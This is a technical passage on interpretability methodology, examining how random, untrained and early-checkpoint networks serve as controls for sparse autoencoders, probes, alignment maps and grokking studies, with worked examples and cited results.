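A researcher can randomise a network in several ways, and the choice determines which rival explanation the comparison tests. For language models, an important part of that choice is how to treat the embeddings. After splitting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, a language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights.

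| Procedure | What it preserves | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weights from before training (step 0) | The architecture and the inputs | The architecture and the inputs are enough to produce the result |
| Redraw each weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained one | Also the typical size of the trained weights | The result comes from how large the weights became, not from how training arranged them |
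| Shuffle the entries within each trained matrix | Also the exact values of the trained weights | The result comes from the mix of values, such as a few very large ones |
| Redraw the weights but keep the trained embeddings | What training stored about each token | The information was already in the embeddings, and the later layers added nothing |
| Keep the trained weights but give each token a new random embedding every time it appears | The trained layers | The analysis finds patterns even in noise |
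| Train a new network on shuffled labels | The architecture, the inputs and the training procedure | Any training on these inputs would produce the result, whatever the labels |

Shuffling a probe's training labels leaves the network unchanged, unlike shuffling the labels the network itself trains on. Researchers can also randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained, as Adebayo and colleagues did in a further experiment, to find out which layers a result depends on.

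The step-0 network is the trained network's true starting point, but weights can grow or shrink a great deal during training, so the two may differ merely because their activations are of different sizes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more closely than step-0 networks did, especially among larger models. They suspect that weight size is the reason. We can be almost as sure that a redrawn network contains no learned algorithm, since it keeps only the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and two numbers per matrix can hardly encode one.

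Keeping the trained embeddings makes the control more similar to the target, but the control then contains something that training produced. This is an advantage if the claim is about what the later layers do, but it contaminates the control if the claim is about what the network learned as a whole. An experiment on place names, described below, shows how much difference this can make.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

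Heap and colleagues used four of these schemes to check a popular way of judging sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns tens of thousands of directions, usually called features, which are too many for anyone to inspect. Researchers therefore show a language model the passages that activate a feature most and ask it to write an explanation, such as "words about economic development". A language model then receives the explanation and new passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. A high score is supposed to indicate that the feature represents something a person can understand.

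The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, whose weights before training (step 0) are public. For each layer they studied, they trained one autoencoder on the trained network and one on each altered version, and scored 100 features from each. On the largest model, the results for the trained network overlapped with those for step-0 weights and for redrawn weights with and without the trained embeddings. Only the version with a new random embedding for every appearance of a token scored close to chance.

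Only that version had its trained layers. The scores therefore depended much more on whether a token had the same embedding each time than on anything the layers had learned. The scores also rose with model size in both random and trained networks. A researcher who looked only at trained networks might have concluded that larger models learn more understandable features.

The finding did not depend much on how Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders. Training on ten times as much data gave similar results for the two model sizes they tried. They also trained a deliberately poor autoencoder, with a small dictionary and only four features active at a time. It was clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but its explanations scored about as well as those from the other autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related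 result for autoencoders with some parts held at random values, which scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

One possible reason is that random layers pass on structure that was already in the text. Suppose that each activation vector is x = Dz + noise, where each column of D is the direction for one concept and z is a list of mostly zeros that records which concepts are present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder that looks for sparse combinations can still find z. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps preserve the sparse structure and may even strengthen it, but they leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

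### A measure that separates trained networks from random ones

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to have simpler features, and they found a measure that shows this. For each feature, they took the passages that activate it most and added up its activation on each distinct token. They then computed the entropy of the activation's distribution across tokens, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the total. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of log 4.

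In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later layers combine words into broader concepts. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

The version with random embeddings also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Its features responded to many unrelated tokens, so the explanations failed. Entropy and explanation accuracy are more informative together. In the random networks, features that responded to more tokens generally had worse explanations. The trained networks also had some features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations. These features are the best candidates for something learned, and an average over all features does not show them.

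The sample features that Heap and colleagues printed for the largest model fit this account. For each of the nine features from random networks, the strongest activations all fell on one token, such as "tasks", "Fest" or "Stark". Of the three features from the trained network, one in the first layer was just as simple, responding to "Security". One from a middle layer responded to "Development" in names like "Economic Development Authority". The third responded to pieces of code and punctuation, and its explanation was so broad that it would fit almost any text. Explanations for single-token features could also be poor. For the "Stark" feature, the language model proposed nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

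### Studies in which the random network did worse

Other researchers had already found clear differences between sparse autoencoders fitted to trained networks and those fitted to random ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer language model and made a random version of it by shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix. Many features of the random version responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the team found no explanations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the text alone would produce.

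In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied language models that had learned chess and Othello from written lists of moves. They looked for a fixed list of facts, such as "there is a knight on f3". To calculate coverage, they found the feature that best indicated whether each fact was true, scored it from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. The reconstruction score measures how accurately the features together reveal the whole board. For chess, coverage was 0.48 on the trained network and 0.11 on a randomly initialised one, and reconstruction was 0.85 and 0.01 respectively. For Othello, coverage was 0.52 and 0.27, and reconstruction was 0.95 and 0.08.

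Heap and colleagues offer explanations for both disagreements. They also found lower scores for random versions of their smaller models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew, so a large gap in a one-layer model is unsurprising. For the board games, they argue that concepts in ordinary language are rare and tend to line up with particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. If so, random layers would preserve something meaningful from a text but not from a list of chess moves.

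It probably also matters that Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations only at the token just before White's move. In a written chess game, that token is part of the move number or its punctuation, so a feature that only detects the token carries almost no information about the board. To score well, a feature has to reflect a position that the network computed from all the earlier moves. In Othello, each token names the square where a player has just placed a disc, so a feature that detects the token carries a little information about the board. This may partly explain why the random network had higher coverage in Othello.

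A common reply to Heap and colleagues is that random networks yield mostly single-token features, which are easy to explain, so the similar scores reflect a weakness in the scoring rather than in sparse autoencoders. The evidence largely supports this, and Heap and colleagues say their results do not rule out that sparse autoencoders find something learned in trained networks. But trained networks have single-token features too. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026), an analysis of 3.5 million features from five trained models, reports that these features are concentrated in the first layer. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of learned concepts unless the researcher also shows that single-token features are not responsible for it.

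Bricken and colleagues also had evidence that does not rely on a random network. They fitted the autoencoder to activations in the middle of the model, so it received no information about what the rest of the model does with them. One feature was active on DNA sequences, and increasing it made the model more likely to predict tokens such as "AGT". If the feature only reflected patterns in the input text, there would be no reason to expect its effect on the output to match what activates it.

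### Counting how many random networks do as well

A random network gives a different result each time a researcher draws new weights, so one comparison may be a fluke. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose a significance test that allows for this. The researcher runs the analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks whose result is at least as large as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

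If the trained network were another draw from the same random family, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 results. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), and p is its chance of ranking at least as high as it did. The 1 in p's numerator counts the trained network itself, so p can never be zero.

This test is much harder to pass than the more common comparison with random guessing, which it replaces. A probe can beat random guessing even on a random network, because the network's activations still carry information about its input. If a review contains the word "awful", for example, the activations will reflect this in a scrambled but consistent way that a probe can learn to recognise. Correcting for the number of tests removed the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon, but it does not help here, because the probe's success is real and the error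 is in concluding that the network learned what the probe detects.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe. The first predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model, averaged over the text. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random versions, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. The second probe predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The trained network easily beat guessing at every layer, but only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

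The third experiment repeated a test by Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2024 that a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the place's name. Méloux and colleagues used a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Their random versions kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. R² fell from 0.45 for the embeddings alone to 0.38 after the random layers. (An earlier version of the paper printed 0.12 for the embeddings, which is inconsistent with a fall to 0.38.) The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the network.

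So most of what the probe could read was already present in the input to the first layer. That information still depended on training, because the model learned its embeddings from text. If the team had randomised the embeddings too, the trained network would probably have scored much higher than the randomised one, and the team might have attributed knowledge stored in the embeddings to the layers.

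### How many random networks are enough?

With 20 random networks, p cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. To pass the usual threshold of 0.05, the trained network has to score higher than all 20. If one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. A non-significant result with 20 networks is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference, since it can happen because a single random network scored high by chance.

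Méloux and colleagues first used 20 random networks, then 100 in a revised version. With 100, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, and the trained network can still pass if up to four random networks match it. The sentiment result was still negative at every layer, which makes it much more convincing.

Testing every layer separately requires more random networks. BERT has 12 layers, and a simple correction for 12 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.004, which a result can reach only with at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer, because it involves only one test.

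Comparing a probe against hundreds of random networks is practical, because the networks need no training and a linear probe is quick to fit. The same comparison is much harder for sparse autoencoders, because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Heap and colleagues repeated their experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. With a single random network, p cannot fall below one half.

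A low p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so readers need the scores as well as the significance. The Leela probe scored 92 percent on the trained network and 15 percent on a random copy. That gap is convincing without a formal test, because random copies of the same network are very unlikely to differ by so much. In the geography experiment, the trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random average, but the improvement in R² was modest. It came to so many standard deviations because the random networks gave almost identical results.

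### Which claims the comparison can refute

If random networks do as well as the trained one, the researcher can't use the result as evidence of learning. This is the comparison's main use, and it applies to any method that a researcher can run on a random network. For example, BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the sentiment probe's accuracy does not show that it did.

If the trained network does better, training changed something that the method can detect. But training changes many things, and the comparison does not show which of them is responsible. A network that looks ahead and a network that has stored thousands of tactical patterns would both outperform a random copy on the probe for the third move, so Leela's large lead on that probe is no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

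Adding networks that have learned something else can narrow this down. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares each network that solves a physics equation with 5 untrained networks and at least 15 trained on different equations. It counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these controls. Networks trained on other equations share the general effects of training, so they are a better match than untrained ones. They are also riskier, because two equations may require some of the same computations. The study rejects a simpler control, which shuffles the values of a physical quantity across space and time. Shuffling removes the smoothness of the real quantity, so every smooth quantity passed easily, whether or not the network had learned anything about it.

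Random networks are also poor controls for tests of whether a network uses some information. In the patching experiments on Leela, for instance, a random copy would have no particular preference for the winning move, so patching any square would have little to disrupt. The control would therefore appear to support the patching test even if the test were badly flawed. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a standard measure of how much a model's predictions worsen when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A random model predicts text very badly in either case, so they regard the measure as meaningful only for the trained model.

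Finally, a positive result on a random network may be correct. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs a simple computation by passing on the sparse structure of its input, and that a sparse autoencoder may be describing this computation correctly. If so, the trained and random networks both contain the features, and the comparison refutes only the claim that training created them. A researcher who claims that a network contains a mechanism, without claiming that the network learned it, would first have to find out whether the random network contains the mechanism too.

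## Can a random network contain the mechanism?

A test can come out positive on a random network for three reasons. The network may already perform the computation. A part of it may do so even though the network as a whole does not. Or the computation may happen only in the tool that the researcher fitted to the network's activations, such as a probe or an alignment map. If the network performs the computation, the control is contaminated and the test may still be sound. But if only the tool performs it, the test is faulty, so a positive result on the trained network is weak evidence too.

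### Number and face units in untrained vision networks

In 2021, Kim, Jang and colleagues showed pictures of dots to a randomly weighted AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They reported in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* that some units responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, even when the size and spacing of the dots varied. They traced this preference to units in an earlier layer whose responses rise or fall as the number of dots grows. A random weighted sum of these responses can peak at an intermediate number. In the same year, Baek, Song and colleagues reported in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* that a randomly weighted AlexNet has units that respond more to faces than to other objects. A simple classifier could use those units to detect faces.

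A positive result on these random networks is correct, because they contain number-selective units. They are therefore a contaminated control for the claim that a trained network contains such units. They are still a good control for the claim that such units exist only because of training, and the positive result refutes that claim.

Later work suggests that the units that are number-selective before training may not be the ones that matter afterwards. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons* (2023), Mistry, Strock and colleagues trained a network modelled on the visual system to recognise quantities. Training drastically changed the units' preferences, and the initially number-selective units were not critical to how the trained network represented number. So the same test can be positive before and after training because of different units.

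Number selectivity is much more likely to arise by chance than look-ahead in chess, since many random sums of rising and falling curves have a peak. Look-ahead requires computing where a piece can go after the opponent's reply, evaluating the result, and carrying that evaluation back to the square of the first move. Random weights would have to fit together at every step. We can therefore be confident that a random network lacks look-ahead, but we have little reason to assume it lacks a preference for some simple quantity.

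### Useful parts of random networks

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues asked whether a random network contains a smaller network that works. They gave every weight a fixed random value and a score. Training adjusted only the scores, and the network used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. In a large random image network, they found a subnetwork that had fewer weights than ResNet-34, a standard network, and classified photographs as well as a ResNet-34 trained in the ordinary way.

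Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a general version that year in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that performs about as well. Pensia, Rajput and colleagues then showed, in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, that the random network needs to be only a logarithmic factor wider than the target.

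By this standard a large random network contains nearly every mechanism, including look-ahead, but the mechanism comes mostly from the search that selects the subnetwork. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ subnetworks, so choosing one can record up to n bits of information about the task, which makes the search a form of training. When the whole random network runs, the unselected weights are active too, and the network classifies no better than chance. The subnetwork's existence therefore doesn't invalidate the random network as a control for claims about what the whole network computes. However, any test that searches for a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour could succeed on random weights if the search is long enough.

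Zhong and Andreas trained even less of the network in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). They left the transformer's internal layers random and trained only the embeddings and the final layer that turns activations into an output. These networks could add numbers, check whether brackets balance, and recall which item had followed another earlier in the input, but they did much worse than fully trained networks at modelling ordinary text. Random layers apparently perform so many different operations that training can find an encoding of the input that makes some of them useful.

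One control keeps the trained embeddings and redraws the other weights at random. The embeddings were trained with the original layers, so there is no reason to expect them to suit random ones, and the control is unlikely to solve the task. But training the embeddings further, even briefly, could give the control the mechanism.

### How an alignment map works

The third possibility, that the fitted tool supplies the computation, is clearest with alignment maps. Suppose a layer's d activations form a vector h. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns h into d new numbers, called latent variables. The researcher assigns each variable in the proposed algorithm to its own set of latent variables and leaves some latent variables unassigned.

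An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. To swap one variable, the researcher:

1. runs the network on both inputs and computes φ(h_base) and φ(h_source);
2. replaces the latent variables assigned to the swapped variable in φ(h_base) with their values from φ(h_source);
3. applies the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and lets the network finish its calculation from there.

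The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The map is essential to the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that matching behaviour under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

A toy network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why researchers need such maps. It computes the AND of two inputs, p and q, which is true only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the total is above zero, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. If we run it on (0, 1) but copy in the first neuron's value from (1, 1), the total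 is −0.26 and the answer stays false. It would have become true if that neuron held p. If we instead undo the rotation, swap in the value of p from (1, 1), and rotate back, the total is 0.08 and the answer is true. The network therefore keeps p and q separate, but along directions that combine both neurons.

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a larger network, so Geiger and colleagues find it by distributed alignment search, which freezes the network and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. They tried it on a network trained to judge whether the objects are equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. With a rotation of the first layer,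 the swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best alignment with individual neurons.

An alignment can be perfectly accurate even if the network has not yet computed the variable. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation then split the variable's representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The layer held both words, and swapping both at once had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. In the network for comparing pairs, a second rotation failed to split the representation of equality into the identities of the objects, which is better evidence that the network had computed equality.

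### The search on a random network

Because the search trains the map to produce the predicted outputs, it might succeed whatever the network does. Geiger and colleagues checked this on random networks that solved the pairs task no better than chance. In small networks, the search could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy at all. The accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, which consisted of 16 numbers.

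They had predicted the rise, reasoning that more random neurons offer more accidental structure to search through. They concluded that the method cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The evidence supports this for rotations of small layers, but in very wide layers the search can produce part of the effect on its own. A researcher who studies a wide layer therefore needs a random network of the same width, since a narrow one could fail to reveal how much of the effect comes from the search.

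### A random network that seems to compute AND

Rotations are a very restricted kind of map. A more flexible map can do far more, as a small example makes clear. Take a network with two hidden neurons and arbitrary weights:

h₁ = 0.5p − 0.8q, h₂ = 0.9p + 0.4q, score = 0.7h₁ − 0.6h₂ − 0.2.

It answers "true" if the score is above zero.

| Input (p, q) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Score | Network's answer | p AND q | Code |
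|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.20 | false | false | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −1.00 | false | false | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.9) | −0.39 | false | false | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (−0.3, 1.3) | −1.19 | false | true | 4 |

The network outputs "false" for every input, so it does not compute AND. The proposed algorithm stores p in a variable V and then computes V AND q. Replacing the base's V with the source's should therefore give the source's p AND the base's q.

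Let φ map the activations for each input to that input's code written twice, so that (0, 1) becomes (2, 2) and (1, 0) becomes (3, 3). We assign the first latent variable to V. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing the base's first latent value with the source's gives (3, 2). No input produces this point, so we may choose where φ⁻¹ maps it. The algorithm predicts 1 AND 1, which is true, so we map the point to the activations (2, 0). Their score is 1.2, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

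There are 16 pairs of base and source. In 12, the two inputs differ, and we can choose a suitable destination for each pair in the same way. In the other four, the inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual answer, which is wrong only for (1, 1). The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 15 out of 16, or 94 percent.

φ⁻¹ computes the AND, because we put it there by looking up each answer. The network contributes only two things: its activations differ between inputs, and some activations would make it answer "true". If we choose different destinations, the same network matches the algorithm for XOR (true when exactly one input is 1) on 14 of the 16 pairs.

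A map that has no effect on the answers would get 12 of 16 right, because the prediction is usually "false". The best linear map, with one latent variable assigned to V, gets 13. A linear map changes the score by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 1) to (1, 1) both change p from 0 to 1, so both swaps shift the score by the same amount. The algorithm requires "false" after the first and "true" after the second. But the base scores are −0.20 and −1.00, so any shift large enough to make the second answer true also makes the first one true. The two swaps that change q from 1 to 0 conflict in a similar way, so a linear map must get at least two swaps wrong.

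### The general theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- The network is injective in its input, which means that different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- It is surjective onto its outputs, which means that at every layer some setting of the activations makes each possible answer the clear winner.
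- It has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- It solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time, following the same plan as the AND example. First, it chooses φ so that each latent variable takes a different value for every state the layer can reach before a swap at that layer. This is possible because there are countably many such states and uncountably many real numbers. Since the network is injective, each latent variable is then enough to determine any variable in the algorithm.

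A swap mixes latent variables from different states. Each new mixture still determines the algorithm's output, and surjectivity guarantees that some activations make the network give that output. Small changes to those activations don't change the output, so uncountably many activations produce it. The proof assigns each new mixture its own unused activations and then extends φ to an invertible function on the whole layer.

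When a state is not a new mixture, the network gives its own answer, so the theorem requires the network to solve the task. Random networks usually don't, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can meet its injectivity requirement, however. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights drawn from a continuous distribution is injective with probability one. In the AND example, the network's failure at the task made the map fail on only one pair, in which the source and the base were the same input. Such pairs are rare in a large collection of inputs, so a random network may score almost as well as one that solves the task.

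### Perfect scores on random language models

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on real networks. For the maps, they used reversible neural networks, whose calculations can be run backwards exactly, and varied the number of layers.

The first task was comparing pairs. On an untrained network with 16 neurons per layer, the most complex map was more than 80 percent accurate. On the trained network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the first, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network represents equality. The flexible map was nearly perfect at every layer, so this pattern vanished.

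Next they studied language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The model reads a short text that mentions Juana and Kristi, then mentions Kristi again as the person giving something away, and stops just before the recipient's name. It should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task.

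The flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on random models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task, but less accurately than with their random versions, the negative controls. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models may confine their activations to a narrow range of directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

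The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, including at the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end of training. Training seems to have made the variable easier to extract. This is a real difference between the trained and random models, but the eight-layer map does not show it.

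Flexible maps do not always succeed. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm for the pairs task that stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in one later step. Even the flexible map scored only around 50 percent. When they gave it only 1,000 training examples, it matched more than 99 percent of them, but with 1.28 million examples it never exceeded 55 percent on the training data. They concluded that the map was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes. A low score can therefore reflect the limits of the map as well as the network.

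### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This blocks the construction in the proof. It also gives sensible results on the largest Pythia model, where the accuracy of linear maps rises roughly in step with the model's ability.

The restriction assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that encode sequences non-linearly. A linear map will miss a variable encoded this way, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the mechanism is absent.

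Linear maps can also produce false positives, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Suppose one direction in the activations separates the inputs by some property, and moving the activations along a second direction changes the output. Even if the network never connects the two directions, a linear map can combine them into one latent variable, so that a difference in the input property moves the activations along the second direction and changes the output.

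Their first demonstration uses a rule that no competent model of English should follow: the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if it is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They fitted a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, swapping the supposed variable strongly shifted the choice between singular and plural verbs, even on sentences held out of the fitting. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

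The second demonstration is more worrying, because the proposed variable is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so they carry a one. Copying "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. The same kind of map produced this behavior in Llama 3.1 8B, although rotations had failed to align the variable in an earlier benchmark. But when the team removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13. The model evidently depends very little on these dimensions, though other parts may have compensated for their loss. It may still carry the one in some other way.

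To help identify such cases, the team also moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For both the agreement rule and the carry, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction controlled the output. For the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching outputs. Perpendicular directions suggest, but don't prove, that the network doesn't connect the two properties.

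### Testing the map on new data

A second response is to test the map on examples that were not used to fit it. This assumes that a spurious map depends on memorised examples and will fail on new ones. The map in the AND example is of this kind, since it lists a destination for every mixture.

Ordinary held-out data is not enough, however. The perfect scores on random language models came from held-out data, and the two false variables in *Parasite Features* also passed on held-out examples. A stricter test uses examples that differ systematically from the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low.

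A map that fails on new names has learned something about particular names instead of the general order that the algorithm uses. The network could still have a variable for the order, which another map might find. Success on new names would show that the map hadn't just memorised names, but it could still rely on a false connection between two directions that exist for all names.

### Reporting accuracy against complexity

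The remaining response is to report accuracy for a range of maps, from simple to complex, instead of a single score. This assumes that a genuine variable needs a simpler map than a spurious one, and that the researcher can measure simplicity. The number of layers is only one possible measure. Researchers faced the same problem with probes and tried remedies such as tests on arbitrary labels, but Sutter and colleagues note that the problem was never settled. They say their own results incline them towards the linear hypothesis for the Pythia task, but that they cannot justify this formally.

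Testing random networks makes the choice of map complexity less arbitrary. The researcher fits every map to both the trained network and random copies of it. If the copies also score highly at some level of complexity, results at that level can't support claims about learning. For the largest Pythia model, this excludes the eight-layer map but not the linear one. If only the trained network scores highly at a given level, that is evidence that training made the variable easier to find.

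Even then, the score may come from a false connection of the kind described in *Parasite Features*. Such a connection needs one direction that cleanly separates inputs by a property and another that reliably controls an output. Training tends to produce both, but a random copy may well have neither. The linear map would then succeed on the trained network and fail on the copy, as it would if the mechanism were real.

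## Does a weaker or earlier version of the network lack the mechanism?

A checkpoint from partway through training matches the target much better than random weights do. It has the same architecture, has learned from the same data, and already has many general skills. A smaller network from the same family shares the data and most of the design. Poor performance on the task doesn't show that either one lacks the mechanism, because a network can fail at a task while containing most of the mechanism for it. The clearest example is a small network that learned to add.

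### A network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

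Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as angles and addition as rotation. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the calculation has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b.
2. The middle of the network combines them into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
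3. The output stage gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One frequency is not enough to clearly separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

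The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Erasing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed the network's performance. Erasing any other frequency did not harm it, and erasing everything except the five improved it.

### The circuit forms before the behaviour changes

Nanda and colleagues then looked for the same algorithm in earlier checkpoints. They measured two altered forms of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They computed the restricted loss after removing everything but the five key frequencies from the output, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. They computed the excluded loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

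| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is the set of parts that carries out a mechanism. This network built its circuit for rotation over 8,000 epochs, while its loss hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the network lost what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours a solution that works with smaller ones.

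Suppose a researcher chooses the checkpoint at epoch 8,000 as a negative control because it answers every training pair correctly but does badly on new ones, as a network that only memorises would. The researcher computes the excluded loss and finds that the checkpoint already depends on the key frequencies. The test is correct, and the checkpoint is a poor control because it already contains at least part of the rotation mechanism. A researcher who didn't realise this would probably conclude that the test cannot tell rotation from memorisation.

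A different test could lead to the opposite mistake. The team also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, and this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. A researcher who relied on this measure would get a weak result at epoch 8,000 and a strong one at the end. The control would appear to work, and the researcher would conclude that the algorithm formed during cleanup, although it had formed much earlier.

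The checkpoint at epoch 1,000 is a much safer negative control, because the network was not yet using the key frequencies. But we know this only because Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered the finished network. Both altered losses also test only for the finished network's five frequencies, so they would miss an early circuit that used others.

### Other networks that can do more than they show

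*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) describes something similar in image generators. At some checkpoints, ordinary prompts failed to produce the requested combination of concepts, but adjusting the internal activations produced it. Replacing the checkpoint's prompt-processing module with the finished network's also worked, and both methods began working at about the same point in training. The networks could evidently generate the combination before ordinary prompts could elicit it.

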